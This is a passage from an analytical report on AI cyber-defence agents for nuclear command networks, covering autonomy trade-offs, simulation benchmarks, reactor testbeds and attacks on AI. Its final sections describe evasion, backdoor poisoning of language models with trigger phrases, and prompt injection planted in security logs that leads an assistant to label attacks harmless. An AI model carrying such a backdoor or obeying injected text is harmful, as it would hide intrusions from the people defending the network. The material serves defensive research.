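Kott argues that users must weigh the harm an agent may cause against the losses if it does not act. On a battlefield, where an enemy may be about to destroy the vehicle anyway, this comparison often favours action. In peacetime NC3, a harmful intrusion on any given day is probably very unlikely, while a badly tuned defence could cause outages every day. The balance might shift in a war, but if operators had never let the software act before, its first real use would come when a failure could do the most harm.

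Requiring human approval before each isolation could reduce this downtime. One person could not review all 10,000 alarms a day, which would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts even at one minute per alarm. But only ten of the false alarms in the example lead to isolation, and one person could review ten requests. If the reviewer stopped nine of them, the relay would be down for 5 minutes a day instead of 50. However, a real intruder could keep working until the reviewer answered.

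The reviewer may also become less accurate over time. A well-protected network may have no hostile events on most days, so nearly every request for approval would be mistaken. A reviewer who had refused thousands in a row might also refuse a justified one, and one who was tired or hurried might approve everything.

Kott goes further and thinks that people who intervene in real time would probably do more harm than good. He compares them to a passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian steps out. The passenger is out of practice, and network events are even less suited to human reflexes than traffic. He would have people shape the agent beforehand, by choosing its goals, rules and training data, and correct it calmly afterwards. This is persuasive for a fight between programs that lasts a few seconds, but less so for isolating a nuclear relay. That decision often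 depends on what else the relay is needed for at that moment, which a duty officer may be better placed to judge than the software. The NATO group's work also describes a middle course, in which the agent acts alone when its confidence is high and asks a person when it is not.

Limiting the agent to responses inside the defender's own network would rule out harm to other people's machines, but it would not protect the relay, which is part of that network. Protecting the relay would require narrower limits. Engineers could let the agent record activity, run decoys and lock settings, but never cut a nuclear communications link. That would end these outages, but a person would have to deal with any intruder on the relay. Alternatively, engineers could let the agent isolate one relay at a time, but never the last working route.

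For critical systems, Kott and colleagues also propose running three versions of the agent and acting only when a majority agrees. If each version independently made the mistaken cut in 1 false alarm in 1,000, two or more would make it together in about 3 false alarms in a million, and the relay would go down by mistake roughly once a month instead of ten times a day. Three versions trained on the same data would share many of their errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

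### What is different about nuclear networks

Much of the traffic on a warning or command network is probably repetitive, because the same machines exchange the same kinds of message on a schedule. This helps anomaly detection, since the software can use a narrow definition of normal. How much it helps depends on the network. In *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, one neural network wrongly flagged 0.56% of harmless traffic as attacks in one dataset and about 0.002% in another.

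Such software could have caught the error behind the false alarm of June 1980, when a faulty chip corrupted routine test messages. A detector that had learned the usual messages would have flagged the change at once, but it might also have flagged a real warning, because a real attack would also have changed the number of missiles reported. A nuclear network almost never carries its most important messages, and no training data contains a genuine order to launch in a nuclear war. Exercises can fill some of the gap if they closely resemble the real thing.

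Examples of attacks are scarce as well. Engineers can train an anomaly detector on normal traffic alone, but without realistic attacks they cannot tell how many it would miss. Public attack datasets are a poor substitute. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* repeats a long-standing criticism that models trained on such data rarely handle the variety of real traffic. A state's own intelligence services and red teams may have better examples, but a rival that has prepared for years would try to make its attack unlike any of them.

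Old equipment makes it harder to install an agent. Some of the weapons in the GAO audit partly shut down when testers ran a basic scan. The NATO group recommends running the agent outside the operating system of the device it protects, so that malware cannot easily deceive it or switch it off. Decades-old hardware may lack the separation or spare computing power this requires. Engineers might then have to monitor only the traffic between machines, without seeing what happens inside them.

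Certification is slow too. Officials told GAO that fully testing a software fix for a weapon could take months. An agent that keeps learning after deployment changes its own behaviour, so earlier tests may not cover what it does later. Operators could freeze the software after testing it, but its model of normal behaviour would then go out of date as they replaced other equipment. Kott and colleagues include a warning that it is debatable whether autonomous agents are worth the extra training and certification where decisions must be reliable under all conditions.

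Many commercial defence products send data to the supplier's cloud, where larger models analyse it and engineers learn from attacks on other customers. A classified network separated from the internet cannot do this, so its agent has to run on local machines and wait for updates carried in by hand. Running the agent locally is easier at a fixed command post, which has more power, cooling and space than a submarine or an aircraft. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, describe a more general conflict between good security practice, which restricts what a system can do and where its inputs come from, and sophisticated autonomy, which needs many functions and many inputs. Connecting the agent to more sources of information also gives an attacker more possible ways in.

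### The defender as a target

An agent that can stop an intruder needs extensive access. The NATO group's requirements include the ability to see all relevant communications, influence every computer the agent protects, and delete or quarantine software without asking permission. Kott calls the agent essentially "a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw". An attacker who gained control of the agent would have the same access, and the network's other defences might treat the attacker's actions as legitimate.

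An attacker who understood what made the agent react might not need to control it. They could fake hostile activity so that the agent isolated a healthy relay, or disguise an intrusion as normal activity. Avin and Amadae note that many models trained on data are vulnerable to this kind of manipulation, and that no robust solution was known when they wrote in 2019. Johnson and Krabill similarly warn that using machine learning to protect a network may give attackers more places to interfere with it.

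Cooperation between agents adds its own risks. In an appendix on security, the NATO group considers an attacker who creates a false agent that joins the network and influences other agents' decisions. A captured agent could also share misleading lessons, so the others learn to tolerate an attack. Secure hardware can verify an agent's software when the machine starts, but the group found that this does not protect against tampering while the software is running.

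The group proposes that defence agents hide from malware that searches for them. In the 28-second example, the agents disguise their messages as ordinary traffic. This may suit a battlefield, but it would be awkward on a nuclear network, where predictable traffic is one of the defender's main advantages. Disguised messages would make that traffic harder to understand, and auditors would have trouble telling a defence agent from an intruder. Agents that copy themselves to other machines would be even harder to account for. The group suggests requiring several nodes to approve each copy and having an agent delete itself if it ends up outside its intended network.

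Designers can reduce the danger by giving the agent fewer powers. Software that receives only a one-way copy of the traffic can raise a false alarm or miss an attack, but it cannot disconnect anything, even if an attacker controls it. Using separate agents, each with authority over a small part of the network, would limit what an attacker gains by capturing one. Both arrangements weaken the defence, since an agent that can only monitor traffic cannot stop a fast attack, and one that sees only a small part of the network may miss an intruder moving between parts.

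### When defence reaches into another country

Unlike the internal responses discussed so far, external responses involve a second state, which raises the cybersecurity dilemma that Lindsay described. Ben Buchanan argued in his 2016 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that a state may break into a rival's networks for defensive reasons, because the best way to learn about a coming attack is often to watch the people preparing it. But the state could later use the same access to attack, so the rival has good reason to prepare for that.

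Suppose country A's defence agent finds an intruder in a warning network and traces the connection to a server in country B. The agent enters the server and disables the intruder's tools. Country A regards this as defence, but country B discovers foreign software on a military server and does not know how many other machines the software has reached. If the server has any connection to B's nuclear forces, B's leaders may fear that A is preparing to disable B's NC3 before a strike. They might disperse their missiles as a precaution, and A might take this as a sign that B is about to attack.

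Johnson and Krabill think this kind of misreading could push leaders towards using their weapons for fear of losing them. They report that Chinese analysts would regard an intrusion into China's NC3 as highly escalatory even if it was only for spying, while Russian analysts tend to see their own command network as more isolated and therefore safer. There would be little time to correct a mistake, since officers at NORAD have less than three minutes to assess and confirm the first signs of an incoming attack. Johnson and Krabill's scenarios are invented, and they acknowledged in 2020 that the effect of AI on nuclear security was still largely theoretical.

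Autonomy would make the dilemma worse. A government that orders an intrusion can first consider how the other side will see it, but an agent with permission to respond externally might enter a foreign network before any official knew. Its government would then have to explain an operation it had not individually approved. The agent might also target the wrong country, since attackers often work through computers that belong to somebody else.

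Entanglement adds to the risk. James Acton's 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement* uses the term for, among other things, nuclear and conventional forces sharing command and warning systems. American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect both nuclear and conventional missiles. In a conventional war, an enemy might attack them to help its conventional missiles get through, and the United States might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

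Avin and Amadae identify two consequences of entanglement for cyber security. Officials often do not consider entangled systems to be nuclear, so these systems get less protection. An attacker may also not know that a system has a nuclear role, and so may expect a much milder reaction than it gets. Both problems can arise without AI, but they could also affect automated defence. An agent operating abroad might enter a logistics or communications server with no way of knowing that nuclear forces also use it. At home, engineers might give an agent on a supposedly conventional network more freedom to isolate machines than they would allow in NC3, even though one of those machines carries warning data.

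There is also a good argument that better defence makes nuclear war less likely. A government that fears losing its command network in the first minutes of a war has reasons to launch early or to let lower-ranking officers launch without its approval. If it trusts the network to survive, it can wait for better information and treat an ambiguous warning as a possible mistake. An internal defence that keeps intruders out of NC3 provides this reassurance without touching anyone else's systems. A rival may benefit too, since it has less to fear from an opponent that feels no need to launch early.

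Rivals may still distrust such a defence. Johnson and Krabill observe that states tend to assume the worst and may see another state's efforts to protect its nuclear forces as a threat to their own ability to retaliate. This fear would be more reasonable if the defender also had weapons that could destroy the rival's forces, because a secure command network would then make a first strike less risky for the defender. False confidence in the defence would also be dangerous, because leaders might trust warning data that an intruder had altered.

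The argument for restraint is therefore strongest for external responses, especially automatic ones. Internal defence can provide most of the reassurance with much less provocation, although outsiders cannot easily verify that an agent is unable to act abroad. Several researchers have proposed that states promise to keep cyber operations away from NC3. Such promises would also be hard to verify, and entanglement would make it hard even to agree on which systems they covered.

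## Tests of AI defenders in simulated networks and reactor testbeds

The estimates so far of false alarms and blocked links rest on assumed numbers. Several research groups have measured what AI defenders do under attack, using simulated office networks, open-source software and the controls of civil reactors. None of these systems is part of NC3, so the results apply to NC3 only to the extent that it resembles them.

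### Learning to defend a simulated network

Many autonomous defence agents learn by trial and error, using a method called reinforcement learning. The agent usually sees only part of the network's state, which is the network's full condition at a given moment. At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Training over many simulated attacks makes the agent more likely to choose actions that lead to a higher total reward.

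The best-known tests are the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges. According to *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025), they come from a defence research partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The early challenges were small. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes the second as a network of 13 computers, in which the defender receives four bits of information about each computer, or 52 in total.

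Learned agents did well in these early rounds. In the first challenge, the defender lost 10 points for every step that an operational server was compromised. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the winner lost only about 8 points on average over 100 steps against the tougher of two active attackers. But the winner had practised against both. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that the team trained one policy for each attacker and a third to choose between them.

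The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, was much harder. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues designed it to test whether a team of learning agents could protect a larger network (*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*). Five agents each defend one part of the network for 500 steps. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains that the simulator generates a new layout for each attack, with 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines in each sub-network. An agent therefore cannot memorise the network.

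An agent in CAGE 4 can examine a machine, set up a decoy, remove a malicious program, block traffic between zones, or wipe a machine and restore it from a clean copy. Restoring takes five steps, and nobody can use the machine in the meantime. The team loses points when users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts an important system.

Hand-written rules beat the learned agents. According to *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026), the rules covered decisions that the learned agents had not mastered, such as which events to ignore and when to restore a machine. The best learned agent, KEEP, came fifth of 14 entries, with an average loss of 194 points against the winner's 114.

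### When the attacker or the network changes

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, re-ran KEEP and H-MARL, the two learned defenders whose code and trained versions are public. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) developed H-MARL in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Rice and colleagues then changed the attacker's priorities without giving it new abilities. The changed attacker took over machines faster, returned more often to those it already controlled and spent more time disrupting services.

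Average losses rose about sixfold, from 187 points to 1,116 for KEEP and from 136 to 843 for H-MARL. Part of this increase is unrelated to training, because any defender would lose more points to a more destructive attacker. Even so, a good score against the standard attacker was a poor predictor of the damage a different one could do.

KEEP also often restored the wrong machines. It carried out about 77 restorations in each simulated attack against the standard opponent, and only 45.6% of them were on machines that had an intruder just before the restoration finished. The other 42 or so wiped healthy machines. On a broader measure that also counts the removal of malicious programs, H-MARL was right about 75% of the time and KEEP 33%, although the two figures were calculated slightly differently.

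Rice and colleagues also found that the simulator discarded any instruction a supervisor sent while an agent was busy, without reporting an error. They tested this with a scripted supervisor that knew where the intruder was and ordered restorations. Against the more destructive attacker, only 60.5% of the supervisor's orders to KEEP and 35.8% of its orders to H-MARL took effect. When the supervisor waited until the agent was free, about 99% took effect, and average losses were 173 points smaller for KEEP and 316 points smaller for H-MARL. This problem is specific to one simulator, but a duty officer supervising an agent in NC3 would face the same danger if the software accepted an order without confirming that the agent had carried it out.

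After repairing faults in KEEP's training program, Rice and colleagues trained it from scratch three times for the same number of rounds. The three versions' average losses ranged from 190 to 317 points. A government that certified one trained agent could not assume that a retrained version would be equally good.

An agent built around a fixed list of machines needs retraining whenever an engineer adds one to the network. KEEP avoids this by representing the network as a graph of machines and the connections between them, and *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* uses a similar method. A fixed command post's network probably changes slowly enough for retraining to be practical, but forces that disperse in a crisis change their network when there is no time to retrain.

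### Language models as defenders

A language model might adapt more easily, because it can read a description of a network it has never seen. In the first attempt to use a team of language models in CAGE 4, *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), the researchers put GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in charge of all five agents. It lost an average of 2,547 points across several attackers, compared with 493 for a version of KEEP that the researchers had retrained. Against one attacker, the language models did worse than no defence at all, though Castro and colleagues thought the scoring was partly to blame because it measures disruption to users better than it measures security.

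The language models were also about 104 times slower, taking 78 minutes for a test that KEEP finished in 45 seconds. In a mixed team, a stronger model sometimes misread messages, for example by attributing a warning to the wrong agent. Each test had only two simulated attacks, and the models are now old.

A later experiment had much better results. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, divided the defender into a planner, which every five steps chose a sub-network to protect, and an executor, which chose the action. The executor could place a decoy, isolate a machine or do nothing. The defender lost between 1 and 50 points for each successful action by the attacker, with larger losses as the attacker got closer to disrupting a server. It lost 10 points for isolating a healthy machine.

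The researchers trained the reinforcement-learning defender separately for each size of network but did not train the language models on the task. The table shows the percentage of steps in which the attacker took over another machine.

| Planner and executor | 15 machines | 100 machines | 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trained by reinforcement learning | 5.3% | 14.9% | 18.0% |
| Large general language model as planner, trained executor | 7.2% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
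| Large general language model as both | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Large cybersecurity language model as both | 1.3% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Small general language model as both | 10.6% | 17.9% | 17.0% |

The large general model, Llama-3.3-70B, also prevented almost all disruption of the attacker's target. It helped much less when used only as the planner, so the choice of individual actions seems to have mattered most. The cybersecurity model did worse on bigger networks, which shows the risk of judging a defender by a small test or by its label.

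Llama-3.3-70B ran on a single graphics processor, so a classified network with no internet connection could host such a model at a fixed site. This removes one obstacle to using AI there.

But Doppalapudi and colleagues did not measure how many healthy machines the defender isolated, which matters a great deal for NC3. They measured how often the attacker took over machines, reached its goal or failed, so a defender that cut off half the network might still do well on all of these measures. The attacker also followed the same scripted sequence each time, and the researchers used only one random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a simulation.

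### Tests on more realistic networks

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, directly measured the harm done by a defender's disruptions. They used a cyber range, a practice network for attack and defence, with 37 virtual machines running ordinary operating systems and security software. Simulated employees did routine work while an automated attacker spent two hours trying to break in. The defender could switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Both the attacker's successes and the defender's disruptions counted against the defender.

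A simple rule-based agent stopped the attacker, but at a high cost to the network's users because it acted on every alert. One reinforcement-learning agent trained only in a simulator also stopped the attacker, with a consistently lower total cost. Five people with experience in log analysis had the lowest cost and handled false positives better than any software agent.

Five people are a small sample, and two hours gave them time to investigate. The result supports having a person approve each isolation in attacks at that pace, but it is weaker evidence for doing so when an attack does its damage in seconds.

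In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model attacker on several ranges, first undefended and then with language-model defenders that could strengthen machines, watch for intruders and respond. The attacker achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals without defenders, depending on the range, and between 0% and 55% with them. In a military intelligence scenario, the number of machines it took over fell from 16 to none.

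A company network was harder to protect. A leading model reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker's progress threefold. A smaller model, designed to run on an organisation's own hardware, detected the attacker ten times sooner than the leading model did, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out of the network. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

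Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, whose models include the smaller one, and others work for the company that supplied some of the cyber ranges, so independent replication would be valuable. The defenders also needed enough access to make them worth an attacker's effort to take over. In one arrangement, a single agent had full administrative control over every machine.

### Finding and repairing software flaws

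AI can also help before an intruder arrives by finding software flaws and writing corrections, known as patches. DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), teams built systems that searched real open-source programs for flaws and patched them, and nobody could intervene after a system had started. Experts had planted flaws in the programs, modelled on real ones. After the competition, the organisers checked the patches by hand.

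The scored final took place in the summer of 2025. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning system, reports that each team had $50,000 for language models, $85,000 for computing, and 6 or 12 hours per task. DARPA announced that August that the seven finalists had together found 54 of the planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average.

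These totals combine all seven teams, so any single system probably did worse. *SoK* (2026), a detailed study of the competition, concludes that the systems could find and patch flaws at scale, but that a gap remained between what their methods could do and how reliably the complete systems worked. More recent models have also been useful on other software. In a two-week exercise in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used several leading models to look for faulty settings in a test copy of its research platform. AISI reports that its staff found and fixed several real problems.

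Finding software flaws may be the easiest of the AI uses in these experiments to justify for nuclear systems. The AI can examine a copy of the code away from the working network, and engineers can check every patch before they install it, so a mistake by the AI wastes their time but does not cut a communications link. A government also has the source code for much of its own equipment, which a foreign attacker may not have.

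The main obstacle is testing the patches that the AI writes. Tests of a fix for a weapon can take months, so finding flaws faster may just lengthen the queue of fixes waiting to be tested. The competition also used widely available programs that came with automated tests, whereas old NC3 software may be written in obscure languages, run only on special hardware, or lack complete source code. An attacker who has stolen that code could also use the same AI to find flaws before the defenders fix them.

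### Reactor simulators and a working research reactor

Of the nuclear equipment used in published tests of AI intrusion detection, civil reactors are the closest to weapon systems. Like some military equipment, reactor controls connect computers to physical machinery, and engineers change them slowly. But reactor controls keep a physical process within safe limits, and NC3 does not. A detector that relies on how temperature and power should change together would therefore have no equivalent way to check whether a launch order is genuine.

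Much of the work uses simulators. The International Atomic Energy Agency supported the development of one, Asherah, at the University of São Paulo. Researchers can use it to study attacks on a pressurised-water reactor without endangering a real plant. *Diagnostics Using Nuclear Plant Cyber Attack Analysis Toolkit* (2023) describes an early trial on a different power-plant simulator. The researchers designed nine attacks that falsified signals and tried several ways to diagnose them. One version of a trained detector gave a false positive, but another did not. A different method was accurate in most cases but missed an attack that resembled the simulator's ordinary background noise.

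The researchers ran the simulator without an attack for 70 seconds, which is far too short to measure how often the detector raises false alarms. A detector that averaged one false alarm an hour would have only about a 2% chance of raising one in that time.

The nuclear engineer Fan Zhang and her colleagues used physical equipment instead. *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (2025) describes their 2019 study, which took measurements from a system that pumped fluid around two loops. The researchers carried out the attacks themselves, which included blocking communications, stealing data and inserting false readings. Trained classifiers monitoring the network and computers detected the attacks on communications with few misses or false alarms. An insider's false readings might leave no trace in the network or computers, so a separate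 model checked whether the physical measurements were consistent with one another.

Defenders of NC3 could borrow the idea of checking a message against an independent physical measurement. Officers did much the same in 1979 and 1980 when they compared reported missile attacks with data taken directly from the sensors. This check works less well for an order, because sensors can't measure a president's decision.

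The most realistic tests use PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) reports that PUR-1 is the only American reactor with fully digital instruments and controls, and that data from real reactors are scarce. Most studies rely on simulated data that are nearly free of noise, gaps and odd values, which makes detection look easier than it is.

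*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment at the PUR-1 reactor in which researchers inserted false data meant to convince operators that the reactor had shut down when it was still at high power. The AI received the same information as the operators and had to identify the falsified signals. The reactor also provided data for tests of replay attacks, in which an intruder hides what is happening by showing old but genuine readings. Stuxnet had a similar effect on the operators at Natanz.

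Here too the researchers designed the attacks and ran them from their own computer, which they had connected to the reactor's network. That is the only responsible way to experiment on a reactor, but it means the tests began with the intruder already inside the network. PUR-1 is also licensed for only 10 kilowatts of heat, while a large power reactor produces around 3 million kilowatts.

As on a computer network, frequent checks demand an extremely low false-positive rate. A detector that checked the signals once a second could raise a false alarm only once in a million checks if it were to average one every 12 days. Confirming such a rate would take months of uninterrupted normal operation, which is hard to get from a research reactor that runs for short periods.

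### What AI attackers achieve when nobody defends

AISI has also tested AI models as attackers on its own cyber ranges, which are small simulated company networks. The model starts with access to one part of the network and tries to complete a long attack without human help. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported the first results for Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. On a range called "The Last Ones", the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

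AISI reported in May 2026 that a later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which makes it the more relevant of the two ranges to weapons and reactors.

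According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, newer models have gone further, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly completing the 32-step attack. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run, performs about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 did some seven months earlier, and costs $46 a run compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. A capability that one company controls may therefore be available to many attackers within a year.

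However, AISI stated in April 2026 that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. It could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI reported the same limits in July. CyberScoop reported that the institute is developing ranges with active defences.

The lack of alarms matters because an attacker with no reason to hide may behave in ways that even a simple detector would notice. The models might do much worse if one alert ended the attempt. But they might also learn to avoid detection, in which case the results on undefended ranges would be a better guide to future performance than they seem.

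AISI's results and those of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues indicate that AI makes it easier to attack a network that nobody is monitoring, and that a competent AI defender can remove much of that advantage. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also cite an earlier contest in which AI attackers and defenders competed directly, with no statistically significant difference between their results. Together, these findings are a good argument for active defence but weak evidence about which side would win on a well-protected network.

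The balance also depends on how much disruption each side can tolerate. An attacker can retry after a failure and usually doesn't mind if a machine crashes, whereas a defender of NC3 has to keep it working. But the defender knows the network and can prepare for years. AISI's models also started with access that an attacker on an isolated network would first have to gain. For nuclear organisations, the most immediate danger is probably to the business networks that intruders reached in 2020 and 2025, which are much more like AISI's ranges than a command network is.

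### Attackers, traffic and costs that the tests leave out

Most of the attackers in the defence experiments were programs that followed a script or a fixed set of probabilities. A state could obtain a copy of the defence agent, or build something similar, and practise against it in private until it found an attack that the agent missed. The language-model attackers could change their plans during a test, but they had only hours to work and no support from an intelligence service. The experiments measured attacks over 100 or 500 simulated steps, or a few hours, so they provide no evidence about an intruder who gets in and stays inactive for years until a war begins.

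Legitimate traffic is harder to imitate than attacks. The simulated employees in these networks do only what their programmers thought of, so the tests may lack much of the odd but legitimate activity that causes most false alarms in practice. None of the tests imitates the traffic of a nuclear crisis. Researchers could learn a lot by running a detector on traffic recorded during exercises and counting its mistakes, though outsiders would probably not see the results.

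The harm from a wrong response is the hardest thing to reproduce in a test, because researchers choose the penalty for it themselves. CAGE 4 deducts one point for each restoration, whether or not the machine had an intruder. If each of KEEP's roughly 42 needless restorations lost it 10 points, its average loss would triple from about 187 points to about 565, even if it behaved exactly the same way. An agent trained under that penalty would restore fewer machines and probably miss more intruders. No laboratory test can set the right penalty for NC3, because it depends on how officials weigh a missed intruder against a blocked order.

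## Tests of attacks on AI systems

Most of the attackers in these experiments targeted the network rather than the AI defending it. An attacker could instead feed a detector misleading data, tamper with its training or covertly give instructions to a language model. Worries about AI in network defence and in nuclear delivery decisions both rest partly on the idea that AI has weaknesses that ordinary software lacks.

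Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, largely support this idea. Their taxonomy of attacks, which NIST published, describes ways of attacking AI "beyond the threats faced by traditional software systems". Three kinds of attack matter most here:

- Evasion happens while the AI is in use. The attacker crafts an input that the model misreads, such as hostile traffic that it classifies as harmless.
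- Poisoning happens earlier. The attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model itself, to plant a fault.
- Instruction injection, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection, affects language models. Text that the model reads in the course of its work redirects it to do what the attacker wants.

AI systems run on ordinary computers, so they face these attacks in addition to the usual attacks on computers. Attacks on the AI itself are hard to rule out. Mathematicians can prove that some encryption methods are secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues write that no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms. Engineers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and stronger attacks have often broken them. One research team bypassed 10 methods of detecting crafted inputs, and another bypassed 13 defences.

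### Evasion

The difficulty of evasion depends on what the attacker knows. Someone with a full copy of the model can calculate which small change to an input will alter the answer. Someone without a copy may be able to send trial inputs and watch the results, and recent methods typically find a change that works in fewer than 1,000 trials. An attacker who can do neither can practise on a substitute model and hope that the same input fools the real one. Researchers have used a substitute to get past a commercial email filter.

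Evasion also happens outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, for human analysts to check. Researchers found that 100 of these were attempts to mislead the detector. The attackers had made simple changes to the pages' images, without using the mathematical methods common in the research literature.

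Malicious network traffic is harder to disguise than a picture because it must still follow the network's rules and carry out the attack. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) criticises many studies of intrusion detectors for ignoring this. Researchers often alter the numbers that summarise the traffic rather than the traffic itself. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri et al., 2026) and *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) both use this method and warn that an attacker might be unable to send traffic that matches the altered numbers. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), just saving manipulated traffic to a file and reading it back made it less effective.

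Researchers disagree about how much evasion matters in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see inside a working intrusion detector or query it freely. It cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of anyone using mathematically optimised evasion in a real intrusion, and argues that most defences against it take a lot of resources for little benefit. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) argues that practical evasion is still possible, and cites tests in which every model lost significant accuracy.

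These positions are closer than they seem, because the first paper accepts that simple changes, which require no knowledge of the model, are practical. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence about states, because their best intrusions may never become known.

The best-established defence is to train the model on crafted inputs labelled with the correct answers. This usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs, and training requires more computation. Even a small loss of accuracy could matter in NC3. On the hypothetical network with 100 million events a day, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.001% to 0.002% would add 1,000 false alarms a day.

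Other methods can guarantee that sufficiently small changes to an input will not alter the answer. Some provide this guarantee for only some inputs, and the most rigorous ones do not work on large models. A nuclear network might still be able to use these, since a small model may be enough to monitor repetitive traffic. Software can also look for signs of manipulation. Two such detectors did well in the study of manipulated traffic, but the simulated attacker did not know about them.

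### Poisoning

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from AISI, Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, tested poisoning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They planted a backdoor, a hidden fault that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. In this case, a trigger phrase was meant to make the models produce gibberish.

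The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the text, which would make large models very hard to poison. If the number of documents matters instead, collecting more text provides little protection and gives an attacker more places to plant them.

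Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a finished model to a task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. The model behaved normally without the trigger, so routine testing would probably not have revealed the fault.

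Making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than sabotaging a defence agent, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that a commercial model goes through. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and safety training, but Souly and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

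Developers can use digital fingerprints to check that nobody has changed a dataset since its publication, but this does not help if the data was poisoned before then. Filtering can remove some poisoned text, but it is hard to find a few hundred bad documents among billions. Developers can also inspect the finished model, though one well-known method requires them to first train thousands of other models for comparison. Some theoretical work suggests that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data.

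An attacker can also corrupt a detector after it is installed. Engineers often retrain the detectors that protect industrial control systems on recent operating data, because the readings drift as a plant ages. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which an attacker used this retraining to make a detector classify false sensor readings as normal, so that it missed the later attack. An agent in NC3 that updated its model of normal behaviour while an intruder was present could fail in the same way.

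### Instruction injection

Instruction injection is the clearest case of a weakness that AI adds. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared it with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an older attack, text that a visitor types into a website runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent this completely by making the database keep commands and data apart. A language model processes both as a single stream of text, and David C wrote that there may therefore never be a complete fix for instruction injection.

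Security work is particularly exposed to this problem because an intruder's own traffic ends up in the logs. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, the small model that did badly in CAGE 4, as an analyst's assistant. They gave it synthetic attack logs containing four kinds of injected text. Their hypothetical attacker had no password and no access to the internal network. An injection succeeded if the model labelled an attack harmless, left it out of a summary or played it down, or recommended doing nothing. The table shows the success rate of the most effective kind of text in each case.

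| Defence | Labelling events | Summarising incidents | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Telling the model that log contents are untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
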